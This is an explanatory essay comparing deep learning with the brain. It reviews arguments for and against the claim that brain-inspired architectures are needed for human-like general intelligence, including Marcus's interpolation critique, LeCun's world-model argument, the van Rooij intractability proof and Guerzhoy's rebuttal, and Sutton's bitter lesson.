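# Can brain-inspired architectures produce human-like general intelligence?

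## What is being compared: deep learning, the brain and general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can learn and perform well across a very wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Almost every leading attempt to build one relies on deep learning, in which engineers train many-layered artificial neural networks by adjusting the strengths of their connections to reduce errors. Some researchers think this method lacks something the brain has, and that copying the missing part is the way to human-like general intelligence. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, McCaleb (2026) gave a typical list of what current systems cannot do: keep a goal steady through a long series of actions, learn continuously from experience, pick up a task from a handful of examples, and cope with situations very different from the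 training data. His research organisation, Astera, has committed over $1 billion over the next decade to brain-inspired alternatives. Other researchers think deep learning is on its way to general intelligence without copying the brain.

Some people think deep learning has already produced general intelligence. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) concludes that "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent", as quoted in Daily Nous's *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test, and adds that no generally accepted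 test exists. Outside evaluators attributed Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. In January, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave AGI a 50% chance within the decade, though not through models built exactly like today's (Fortune, 2026).

### How a deep network computes and learns

An artificial neural network consists of units, or artificial neurons, and each unit does a small sum. It takes in some numbers, multiplies each one by a weight (a number that sets how much that input counts), adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function:

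output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is a constant that shifts the total, and f is often the rule "replace anything below zero with zero". With inputs of 0.5 and 2, weights of 3 and −1, and b at zero, the total is −0.5 and the unit outputs 0. If the first weight were 5 instead of 3, the unit would output 0.5. A layer is many of these units side by side, and a deep network stacks layers so that the outputs of one become the inputs of the next. Without f, adding layers would not let the network compute anything new, because a stack of weighted sums is equivalent to a single weighted sum.

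Training sets the weights, which start out random. The network receives an example and produces an answer, and a formula scores how wrong the answer is (the loss, L). Backpropagation then works backwards from the last layer to the first, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Every weight takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

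w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η sets the size of the step. Engineers repeat this update over enormous numbers of examples. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron learned by adjusting its weights in 1958, but researchers could not easily work out which weights had caused an error once a network had more than a couple of layers. Backpropagation solved that problem, and Geoffrey Hinton and his colleagues wrote the influential paper on it in 1986. Even so, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), networks only reached dozens and then hundreds of layers in the 2010s, when computer scientists learned to run the calculations in parallel on smaller chips.

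Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind most of the current claims about AGI, nearly all use a kind of deep network called the transformer, which dates from 2017. It produces text like this:

1. A program splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, with a tag for its position.
2. In each layer, a step called attention lets every token draw on the tokens before it. The network computes a "query" list for the current token and a "key" list for each earlier one, and multiplies them together to get a relevance score. The higher the score, the more information flows across. In "the cup fell off the table and it broke", the token "it" can draw mostly on "cup".
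3. Ordinary units then process each token separately, and the next layer repeats both steps.
4. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the whole network again.

*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly small current model that has 16 billion weights and uses 2.8 billion of them for each token.

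Engineers first train an LLM to predict text, then tune it further, for instance with rewards based on human feedback. After that, the weights usually stay fixed. The introduction to *SoftModel* (2026) calls this a freeze and gives the technical reason for it: new training interferes with old skills (catastrophic forgetting), and the standard remedies all make parts of the network harder to change. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) gives an institutional reason. A released model gathers benchmark reports, safety reviews, integration tests and sign-offs that all refer to one exact set of weights, so they no longer apply if the weights change. The freeze therefore comes partly from the way companies release software, though critics of deep learning tend to treat it as a defect of the architecture.

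A model with fixed weights can still learn within a session, because its input can include what it has already read and written. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much this matters in a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. Astra's best score was 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the test setup also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests.

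### How a brain computes and learns

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections between them, called synapses. That is about 6,000 synapses for every weight in Instella-MoE, although a synapse is much more complicated than a weight, which is a single number. A neuron receives chemical signals (neurotransmitters) on its branching dendrites. Some of these make it more likely to fire and others make it less likely. If the combined effect is strong enough, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down its axon and releases neurotransmitters onto other neurons at its synapses.

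A single spike is all-or-nothing, but the rate and pattern of spikes also carry information. Quanta Magazine gives the example of a maggot neuron, with 130 inputs and 200 outputs, that fires faster the further the maggot's body stretches. An artificial unit's output roughly represents this firing rate but leaves out the timing of the spikes. Matching the behaviour of one biological neuron takes an artificial network five to eight layers deep.

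Brains learn largely by changing the strength of synapses. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that a connection grows stronger when one cell repeatedly helps to fire another. That rule is local, meaning that the change at a synapse depends on what is happening there, including the activity of the two cells and the presence of neuromodulators, slower chemicals that spread across whole regions and alter how neurons respond. Backpropagation instead needs a precise error signal for every weight, calculated from the network's final output. How much the brain differs from this remains an open question. *Beyond scaling* (Wack, 2026), a theoretical paper, sorts vertebrate intelligence into four levels according to how each kind of brain generates and spreads backpropagated feedback signals, so on that theory the brain has its own version of backpropagation.

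Four parts of the brain matter most for the designs that people have tried to copy.

- The cortex is the folded outer sheet, and it does much of the work of perception, language and planning. In vision, early areas respond to lines and later ones to whole shapes, with a great many connections running back the other way.
- The hippocampus lies deep in the temporal lobe and quickly stores particular events. People who lose it on both sides can keep old skills and knowledge but form almost no new memories of what happens to them. On the standard account it replays recent events, partly during sleep, and the cortex slowly absorbs them.
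- The hypothalamus is a small region that regulates hunger, thirst, body temperature and stress hormones.
- The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord. It controls breathing and wakefulness, and it contains many of the cells that release neuromodulators such as dopamine.

The hypothalamus and brainstem are mostly hardwired, and they shape much of what an animal wants. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes groups them with a few neighbouring regions and calls the group the steering subsystem.

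| | Large language model | Brain |
|---|---|---|
| Signalling | Numbers that pass from layer to layer in discrete steps | Spikes, whose rate and timing both matter, plus slower chemical signals |
| Learning rule | Backpropagation from one overall error | Mostly local changes at synapses, under the influence of neuromodulators |
| Feedback connections | None within a pass; each new token goes back in as input | Throughout |
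| Memory | Fixed weights, plus the text in the input | Synapses that keep changing, with the hippocampus for recent events |
| Energy | Data-centre chips | About 20 watts |
| Source of goals | Training objective, human feedback, the user's instructions | Inborn drives, which experience then shapes |

### Four levels of copying

"Brain-inspired" covers designs with very little in common, because a designer can copy the brain at any of four levels:

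- Neurons and hardware. Intel's Loihi chip, from 2017, has artificial neurons that communicate in spikes.
- The learning rule. Srikanth Ramaswamy's group at Newcastle University has theorised that giving networks the kind of information neuromodulators carry would help them to learn continuously.
- Circuit layout. Convolutional networks, which recognise objects in images, follow a simplified version of what David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found in the visual cortex of cats: units that detect edges feed units that detect larger shapes.
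- Goals and rewards. A designer could give an agent built-in drives that play the part of the hypothalamus and brainstem, which is the kind of design Byrnes studies.

A designer can pick one level and ignore the rest. For example, engineers often train spiking networks with backpropagation, and an agent with brain-like drives could run on ordinary chips. So a failure at one level is weak evidence about the others. McCaleb wants Astera to work on adapting continuously, working out which action earned a rare reward, and building layered memory. These problems mostly concern the learning rule and circuit layout.

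Ordinary neural networks already copy the brain a little. The idea of a network of simple on-off neurons dates from 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts tried to describe the nervous system, though the science historian Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine that their framework is "complete rubbish" as biology. According to The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, AI also took from neuroscience reinforcement learning, the principle that connection weights store information, and dropout, which switches units off at random during training, much as synapses sometimes fail. Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022), in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, called neuroscience an essential driver of progress in AI.

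The transformer fits that history badly. In *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI*, an interview with Middlebrooks (2024), Zador called transformers "almost a counter-example" to the successes of the approach. By contrast, a survey by Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) treats transformer attention as mirroring processes in the brain. The Transmitter has the better case on the mechanics. Attention in a brain means selectively turning processing up or down according to expectation or will, whereas attention in a transformer scores the relationship between every pair of words by multiplying one set of activity by another, which is awkward for neurons. Adding feedback loops would not make a network brain-like either, since existing networks with such loops often depend on operations that are easy for a digital computer but hard for a circuit of cells. The two camps therefore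 disagree about how much more of the brain to copy, and at which level.

### General, human-level and human-like

People often confuse three properties when they argue about AGI. A system is general if it can learn and perform well across a very wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. It is human-level if it does as well as people on the tasks measured, by whatever means. It is human-like if it resembles people in how it learns, generalises and makes mistakes.

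A system can be human-level, general or human-like without being the other two. A pocket calculator adds better than any person, so it is at least human-level at addition, but it can do little else and never learned anything. An early LLM would attempt a sum, a poem or a legal question, and often did all of them badly, so it was general in its range without being human-level or learning as people do. A program that learned to add from a few dozen worked sums, as a seven-year-old does, and made the same carrying mistakes would be human-like, but narrow and worse at addition than most adults.

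Much of the disagreement over whether AGI is here comes from people having different properties in mind. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that AGI came with the first language models, because anyone could ask them to do an open-ended set of things. That is a claim about generality, and he grants that LLMs differ from people in an important way. Brain damage can take away a person's language and leave their mathematics and chess intact, while an LLM has no clean separation between language and reasoning. Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, objects in the same article that a truly intelligent system should not have to train on the entire internet. His objection is mostly about how the machine learns. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) objects that current models still fail when a task changes in small ways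 that people hardly notice. A higher test score would not answer either objection.

GPT-6 Astra's play on ARC-AGI-3 is a harder case than the calculator. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, and Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. On that measure it is better than human-level at something that looks a lot like learning. But the measure counts only experience inside the game, and Astra had already trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. It also kept track of the games in an algebra-like shorthand of its own, and the run cost about $17,300. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and does not claim that Astra qualifies. The games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike the real world.

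## The case that deep learning cannot reach general intelligence

Some researchers think that deep learning will never reach general intelligence, however much data and computing power it gets. Their five main arguments differ greatly in how much they would rule out if correct. A version of one argument would rule out only models that learn mainly by predicting text. Another argument would rule out any machine that learns from examples to behave like a person, including brain-inspired ones.

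### Networks only interpolate

The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks handle inputs that resemble their training data but fail on inputs that are really new. His book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) gives a simple example in which a small network learns to copy binary numbers. Every number in its training data is even, so the last digit is always 0. The network copies 0110 correctly, but when given 0111 it also answers 0110. A person who had seen the same examples would guess that the rule is "repeat the input" and answer 0111.

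This happens because training changes each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. The last input was 0 in every example, so the weights on it stayed at their random starting values, and training on more even numbers would not change them. The network also learned to make its last output 0 whatever the other digits were.

Marcus argues from cases like this that a deep network is reliable only within the range of its training examples, whereas general intelligence requires coping outside that range. A bigger network with more data would therefore cover more ground without becoming general. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, defined intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. He argued that enough training data can produce almost any single skill, so a high score on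 a familiar task is weak evidence of intelligence. Both men expected large networks to keep failing at unfamiliar tasks that people find easy.

One problem with this argument is that "interpolate" has more than one meaning. In the strict geometrical sense, a new input is an interpolation if it falls inside the shape that the training examples enclose. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) showed that this almost never happens once the data has more than about 100 dimensions, and even a tiny photograph has thousands. A network that recognises a new photo is therefore extrapolating in this sense. Chollet uses the word more loosely, to mean that the network interpolates within its internal representation, where photos lie on a much simpler surface. That may well be true, but it is hard to test because nobody can say beforehand which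 new tasks lie on the surface.

Marcus's copying example also depends on how the network is wired. His network had separate weights for each digit, so what it learned about the other digits could not carry over to the last one. A network that applies one set of weights to every digit gets 0111 right, so backpropagation itself does not cause the failure. Convolutional networks share weights this way, and transformers do much the same.

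Chollet's prediction held for about five years. LLMs that answered immediately solved very few of his original 2019 puzzles. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, did well on them. Chollet accepted that this was a real break with earlier models and guessed that o3 was searching through possible solutions instead of retrieving a stored one. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is further evidence against the strong form of the argument. o3 and Astra are deep networks, as were the models that failed the early tests by answering without reasoning first.

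Marcus also attributes the recent progress to engineers attaching code interpreters and other symbolic tools to LLMs, which is close to what he had been recommending. He may be right about some of the progress. If so, deep learning needs to be combined with ordinary software.

### They have no model of the physical world

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, thinks that LLMs are a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence. Roughly, he argues that before small children can talk, they know that unsupported objects fall and that a ball behind the sofa still exists, things people rarely write down. To plan, an agent has to predict what its actions would do, which requires a model of the world. LLMs learn how people describe the world and then produce one token after another, with no separate step for predicting the consequences. On this argument, LLMs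 of any size should produce fluent text but plan poorly.

LeCun has added a piece of arithmetic. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course for good. Then the probability that an answer of n tokens is still on course at the end is

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 1%, a 100-token answer has a 37% chance of being correct, and a 1,000-token answer has about a 0.004% chance. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never recover from one. Reasoning models often backtrack after a mistake. Astra's run through ARC-AGI-3 was far longer than 1,000 tokens, and by this formula it should have failed almost at once.

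Jeff Hawkins, who founded the neuroscience company Numenta, argued in *A Thousand Brains* (2021) that people learn what a cup is by moving their eyes and fingers over it, and that the cortex stores the result as a model of the cup in space. On this view, a system that never moves its sensors can't have that kind of knowledge, so text and still images will not be enough.

The evidence on whether LLMs have world models is mixed. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could read the positions of the pieces from the network's internal activity, and when they edited that activity to flip a piece, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. So predicting text-like sequences can produce a model of what generated them. But Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024), in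 *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained a transformer on taxi routes in New York and found that it gave valid directions nearly every time, even though the map implied by its answers contained streets that do not exist. When they closed about 1% of the real streets, its accuracy fell to 67%. The wrong map worked only until conditions changed, which is roughly what LeCun would expect.

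Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that AGI is already here, and the lack of a world model is among the objections they answer. They also complain, as Daily Nous reports, that sceptics ask more of LLMs than of people, whom we "credit" with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. This complaint is fair when applied to conversation, but it has less force against Hawkins, since nearly everyone we credit with intelligence also has a body and has spent years using it.

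LeCun's own alternative is still deep learning. He calls it a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), and on video it works like this:

1. An encoder network turns the visible part of a video into a list of numbers that describes it.
2. Another encoder does the same for a part that the designers have hidden.
3. A predictor network uses the description of the visible part to guess the description of the hidden part.
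4. Backpropagation adjusts the weights to shrink the gap between the guess and the real description.

The predictor doesn't have to reproduce every pixel, so it can ignore details such as how each leaf flutters. If the encoders gave every video the same description, prediction would be perfect but useless, so the designers add safeguards against that. Meta's V-JEPA 2, from 2025, learned from over a million hours of video, and after a further 62 hours of robot recordings it could plan simple movements for robot arms. Its encoders are transformers, as LLMs are. LeCun objects to what LLMs learn to predict, so someone who accepts his argument has a reason to train a different deep network but no particular reason to copy the brain. Hawkins's argument does give a reason to copy the brain, because he thinks the cortex's way of learning through movement is the missing part.

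### They are skills without coordination

A person cooking dinner uses vision, memory, planning and movement together, and each affects the others. In *Towards Neurocognitive-Inspired Intelligence*, Amiri Golilarz, Al Khatib and Rahimi (2025) argue that AI lacks this integration and that most current models specialise in one function, such as perception, language or control. In the brain, attention, perception, memory and reasoning work as one control system, so goals change what a person notices and memories change how they reason. A system assembled from separate skills will therefore stay brittle when a situation calls for several at once or when the goal changes halfway.

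Proponents of neurocognitive-inspired intelligence trace AI's weaknesses to a lack of mechanisms found in the brain. They link poor generalisation to the hippocampus and the association cortex, which combine information from different senses. They link weak reasoning about sequences of events to the prefrontal cortex and the basal ganglia, which help to plan and select actions. Inflexibility they link to neuromodulators and to loops between the cortex and the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Their proposed system would combine a loop between perception and action, layered representations, an attention-like filter, inference from memory, and continued learning without labelled data.

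The paper presents a blueprint, with diagrams and case studies from healthcare, industrial safety, education and robotics, but no working system, so there is no result to compare with an LLM's. The blueprint copies the brain's functions but leaves open how to implement them. To predict the system's sensory input, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues suggest variational autoencoders and generative adversarial networks, both of which are deep networks trained with backpropagation. A deep learning company could adopt most of the plan without changing its methods.

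Qureshi, Sapkota and colleagues (2025), in *Toward General-Purpose AI*, make a more cautious case. The models they surveyed do well on many tests but still have gaps in abstraction, in combining known ideas and in handling unfamiliar inputs. In ordinary use, the models also don't automatically carry what they learn in one session into the next. The researchers' working hypothesis is that coordinating specialised functions over time is a central bottleneck, and that larger models alone will not remove it. They see four ways to supply this coordination, each based on a different idea of what it requires: LLM agents, systems of several modules or models, hybrids of networks and symbolic programs, and biologically inspired models.

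Qureshi and colleagues also name the rival explanations that weaken their argument. Scaling laws describe how a model's errors fall predictably as its size, data and computing power increase. Emergent abilities are skills that seem to appear only in models above a certain size. Test-time compute means letting a model reason for longer before it answers. If any of these closes the gaps, coordination was not the bottleneck. Qureshi and colleagues propose no architecture of their own and think current tests are too narrow to show which form of coordination will scale.

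ARC-AGI-3 has since provided a rough test of the hypothesis. Astra did much better on it once its hidden reasoning carried over between requests, which supports the idea that coordination over time matters a lot. But engineers got this gain by changing the software around the model, so coordination can be a real bottleneck even if fixing it doesn't require the brain's kind of coordination.

### The bottlenecks are inherent

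Sublime (2024), in *The AI Race*, argues more broadly that deep networks are by nature a poor basis for AGI. The conference version (Sublime, 2025) has the same title and abstract, so the two publications amount to one argument.

Sublime argues that an AGI should handle a wide range of tasks, adapt to new ones, come up with new ideas, reason with common sense, and remember earlier problems and solutions well enough not to repeat its mistakes. He treats consciousness as optional. He then reviews game-playing systems, image generators and chatbots, all of which use deep neural networks, and finds that none meets all these requirements. He concludes that the technology itself causes the shortfall, so future versions will have it too. He also concludes that the danger of the AI race lies in how people use these limited systems and how little governments regulate them.

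His best example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing StarCraft II, a war game in which players gather resources and fight in real time. AlphaStar beat top professionals after the equivalent of 200 years of play, but at first it could play only one of the game's three races, and only on maps it had trained on. A human beginner can switch to a new map without trouble and can still play, though badly, after switching race. In some matches, AlphaStar also misjudged whether it was winning and then behaved erratically.

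These failures don't show that the limits are inherent. AlphaStar had trained on a few maps and one race, so its failure elsewhere fits narrow training as well as a flaw in neural networks. Later in 2019 it reached the top league with all three races, but DeepMind trained a separate main agent for each, so the result supports both sides. Sublime's own account of AlphaGo Zero, another DeepMind program, counts against the item on creativity. He credits the program, which learned Go without studying human games, with moves that people would never have considered.

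Showing that a limit is inherent requires explaining what about deep networks prevents them from ever having the property in question. Marcus gave such an explanation for his copying network, but it turned out to apply only to networks with separate weights for each digit. Sublime's definition of AGI is also very demanding, because it requires a system that could outdo humans in every intellectual task. A system could fall far short of that and still be generally intelligent.

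Sublime's prediction looks strongest on his memory requirement, since companies still release most LLMs with frozen weights. But notes and stored reasoning now provide some memory outside the network, and companies freeze the weights partly as a matter of procedure.

### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

The other arguments rest on what networks have failed to do so far, but van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) offer a mathematical proof in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that human thinking is a form of computation, so a machine could do it in principle. But they claim that nobody could ever find the right program by learning from data, because it would take an astronomical amount of time.

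**The learning problem.** They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes from D, a distribution of pairs that each consist of a situation s and something a human might do in it, b. The examples contain no errors or bias. She may use any learning method, including ones that no one has invented yet. Her task, which the authors call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than K bits, that satisfies

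Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ is the set of human-like ones in situation s, and n is the number of bits it takes to describe a situation. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing, and ε(n) is the margin by which she has to beat it. The margin can be tiny, as long as it stays above 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and ten of them are human-like, guessing succeeds 1% of the time. With n at 100 and d at 2, a program that succeeds 1.01% of the time would be enough. Her method doesn't have to work every time, as long as its chance of success is not negligible in the same sense.

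**The reduction.** To show that this is hard, the authors connect it to a problem that they call Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone hands over a source of examples (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit, and promises that one of two things is true. Either an efficient program of at most k bits predicts y from x perfectly, or no program of that size predicts it better than a coin toss, apart from an advantage of at most 1/2^(n^(1−δ)), which shrinks faster than any 1/nᵈ. The task is to say which. The proof then runs by contradiction:

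1. Suppose a fast method M solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Feed M the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating x as the situation and y as the behaviour, with K equal to k.
3. Run M many times, test each program it produces on fresh examples, and keep the best one.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

If a perfect program exists, M will very probably find one that beats chance. If none exists, there is nothing for M to find. A fast M would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, but that problem has no fast solution, so M cannot exist. This result is called the Ingenia Theorem.

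The last step depends on *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (Hirahara, 2022), which proves that telling the two cases apart is NP-hard under randomised reductions. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as fitting a set of exams into a timetable without clashes. The result means that a fast method for this one problem would give a fast method, with some use of random numbers, for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. The theorem therefore relies on an unproven assumption, slightly stronger than the conjecture that P does not equal NP. The critics do not dispute this assumption.

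Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI that companies build in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which looks human-like in casual use but not under careful testing. They argue that building a mind piece by piece won't help either, because putting the pieces together quickly would also contradict the theorem.

The main reply comes from Guerzhoy (2024), who argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that D changes its meaning partway through. D is the distribution of human behaviour in the description of the engineer's task, but in the proof the learning method M has to handle any D that a fast program can generate samples from. The theorem therefore shows that no fast method can learn every such distribution, which computer scientists already knew. It leaves open whether human behaviour is one of the learnable distributions.

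Human behaviour has a lot of structure. A person's chess moves obey the rules of chess, and natural images have regularities that random pixels lack. In a typical unlearnable distribution, by contrast, the "behaviour" might be the output of a cryptographic hash function, which is designed to scramble its input beyond recovery.

Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would work just as well if "human behaviour" were replaced by "labels for the pictures in ImageNet", a well-known set of photographs that a deep network learned to label in 2012. Since someone might object that this network did not see as people do, he gives the simpler example of sorting images by whether their average brightness is above or below 128, on a scale from 0 to 255. A proof that this task is intractable would obviously be wrong, and nothing in the original proof distinguishes this task from reproducing human behaviour.

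Repairing the proof would require an exact mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. Guerzhoy doubts that the proof can be repaired by arguing that people sometimes carry out arbitrary algorithms, which would make parts of D as hard as the worst cases. He points out that people have small working memories and use pen and paper for long calculations, and that learning gets much easier if the data includes the written steps. He claims only that the theorem leaves open whether human behaviour is learnable.

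The theorem has another weakness, which comes from K, its limit on program size. In the hard cases that Hirahara constructed, the right answer is whether certain bits of x add up to an odd or even number. He notes that finding such a rule from examples is easy with Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations. The hard part is deciding whether a program much shorter than the obvious one can express the rule. The obvious program needs only about one bit of storage for each bit of x, to record which ones to add, so an engineer could solve one of these cases by allowing a slightly longer program. Real engineers can usually do that, and van Rooij and colleagues agree that Ingenia can buy more space. They could avoid this problem by using results from cryptography, which cover learners with no such size limit, but those results also concern distributions that someone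 designed to be hard.

**How fast the cost grows.** Even a sound proof would not by itself show that the cost is astronomical. NP-hardness suggests that the cost grows faster than any polynomial in n, but such growth rates vary widely. At n = 1,000, 2ⁿ steps is a number with 302 digits, while 2^√n is about three billion steps, which a laptop can manage in seconds. We also can't infer from a growth rate how large n is for ordinary human life.

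The theorem requires only a slight improvement on guessing, and present systems seem to achieve that, at least for text. Writing is human behaviour, and an LLM chooses among something like 100,000 tokens. LLMs nearly always produce a sensible next word, which random choice would almost never do. Van Rooij and colleagues would answer that this is the decoy effect, and that anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it critically enough. Strict tests do often reveal strange errors, but those errors are far from showing that a system is no better than chance.

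The theorem is also only about imitation, because AI-by-Learning is the problem of finding a program whose behaviour resembles that of people. AlphaGo Zero became better than any human at Go without studying human games, so it was not solving that problem. The theorem would also not cover a general system that learned mostly from its own trials. Van Rooij and colleagues apply their result to both human-like and human-level AI, but a system can be human-level at a task without acting like a person.

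The theorem would also rule out brain-inspired systems if they learn from examples of human behaviour. Ingenia may use any method and any type of program that is at least as expressive as an ordinary neural network. Her options include spiking neurons, cortical columns and local learning rules, and the proof applies equally to all of them. The theorem therefore can't be used to favour a brain-like design over LLMs if both learn from such examples.

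The only exception to the formal problem is to measure the wiring of a real brain and copy it directly, which would provide information that samples of behaviour don't contain. Most brain-inspired designs borrow a principle from the brain and then train on data, which is far from copying its wiring.

Children are also a difficulty for the theorem. A child comes to behave like the people around it within a few years and from limited experience. The obvious explanation is that it inherits a brain with a good inductive bias (a built-in tendency to learn some patterns more easily than others). Guerzhoy makes the same point about machines, arguing that a problem that is hard for a blind search may be easy for a learner with the right bias. His example is the convolutional network, whose bias suits natural images. Engineers took that bias from the visual cortex. The main reason for doubting the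 theorem therefore gives brain-inspired AI a little support, though the theorem itself gives none.

### Which arguments favour copying the brain?

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) sorts doubts about LLMs by the kind of limit involved: the task might be uncomputable, intractable or unlearnable, the network might be unable to represent the answer, or the idea of machine understanding might be a category error. For anyone choosing what to build, it also matters whether the limit applies to all learning machines or only to a particular design. A brain-like learner would fail too if learning human behaviour is intractable, whereas another design might succeed if the problem is that text prediction leaves out something important.

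| Argument | What it would rule out | What its holders favour |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolation (Marcus, Chollet) | Deep networks on their own | Networks combined with symbolic programs or program search |
| World model (LeCun) | Models that learn mainly by predicting text | Other deep networks, which predict abstract features of video |
| World model (Hawkins) | Systems that don't learn through movement | Designs that copy cortical columns |
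| Coordination | Separate skills with no lasting shared state | A brain-modelled framework (Amiri Golilarz and colleagues); any of four approaches (Qureshi and colleagues) |
| Inherent bottlenecks (Sublime) | Deep networks in general | Some other basis for AGI |
| Intractability (van Rooij and colleagues) | All learning from samples of human behaviour | Using computation to build theories of the mind, with no attempt to build one |

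Only Hawkins and Amiri Golilarz et al. argue directly from a flaw in deep learning to a brain-based design. Their argument also assumes that the brain's way of supplying the missing ability is the only practical one, or at least the best. Convolutional networks are a good precedent for this assumption, since structure borrowed from the visual cortex made learning from images much easier. But in 2020 Google researchers showed that a transformer, which has much less of that structure built in, could match the best convolutional networks at image recognition when first trained on enough images.

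## The case that deep learning does not need to copy the brain

The Google experiment helps to explain why many engineers see no need to copy the brain. When the researchers trained on about 1.3 million images, the transformer did slightly worse than convolutional networks of similar size. When they trained on 300 million, it did better. The convolutional networks' structure, which engineers had taken from the visual cortex, had been making up for a shortage of data.

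People who generalise from results like this think that more computation, more data and ordinary engineering will fix deep learning's flaws sooner than copying the brain will, especially since nobody yet knows which of the brain's features matter. They can hold this view without claiming that current LLMs are enough or that neuroscience is useless.

### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for this view comes from Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that can use more and more computation win in the long run, by a wide margin. He named two such methods, search (trying out a great many possibilities) and learning.

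Chess is one of his examples. Many researchers had tried to write down what strong players understand about the game. But in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by examining about 200 million positions a second, although its programmers also gave it plenty of chess knowledge. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, programs that relied on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did more calculation, and those methods later lost to deep networks.

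Sutton's explanation is that researchers plan as if their computing power were fixed, while its price keeps falling. Suppose the price halves every 18 months, and built-in knowledge lets a program match a rival with four times the computing power. After three years the same money buys four times the power, and after ten years about 100 times. Both programs get the cheaper computing, but Sutton also claims that built-in knowledge usually complicates a program in ways that stop it from making good use of the extra power. The program does better at first, then stalls, and a simpler method overtakes it. He called the lesson bitter because researchers like to see their own understanding rewarded.

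For language models, the return on computation follows a regular pattern. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a model's error in predicting text (L) falls with the computation that goes into training it (C) roughly as

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the computation cuts the error by about 11%, and halving the error would take about a million times the computation. The gains are therefore predictable but take more and more computation. The formula only describes text prediction, so it can't be used to predict which skills will appear at a given error, or whether they will add up to general intelligence.

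Sutton also argued that the contents of minds are too complex for simple theories, so designers should build in methods for discovering structure and leave out their own ideas about space, objects or other agents. This argument counts against some kinds of brain copying much more than others. A system based on Hawkins's proposal that the cortex stores models of objects in space would come close to what Sutton warned about if a designer built in the spatial part by hand. A learning rule taken from synapses would be a general method, so the lesson gives no reason to reject it. Brain-like chips would even fit the lesson well if they made computation cheaper.

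The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (Brooks, 2019). He pointed out that convolutional networks, one of deep learning's great successes, have built into them the human knowledge that a cat is still a cat when it moves to another part of the picture. He added that people design each network's architecture, that networks need far more examples than humans do, and that chips were no longer improving at the old rate. The transformer has since weakened his example, but people designed the transformer too, so his point about design stands. The defensible version of Sutton's lesson is that knowledge about how to compute has lasted better than knowledge about what the world contains.

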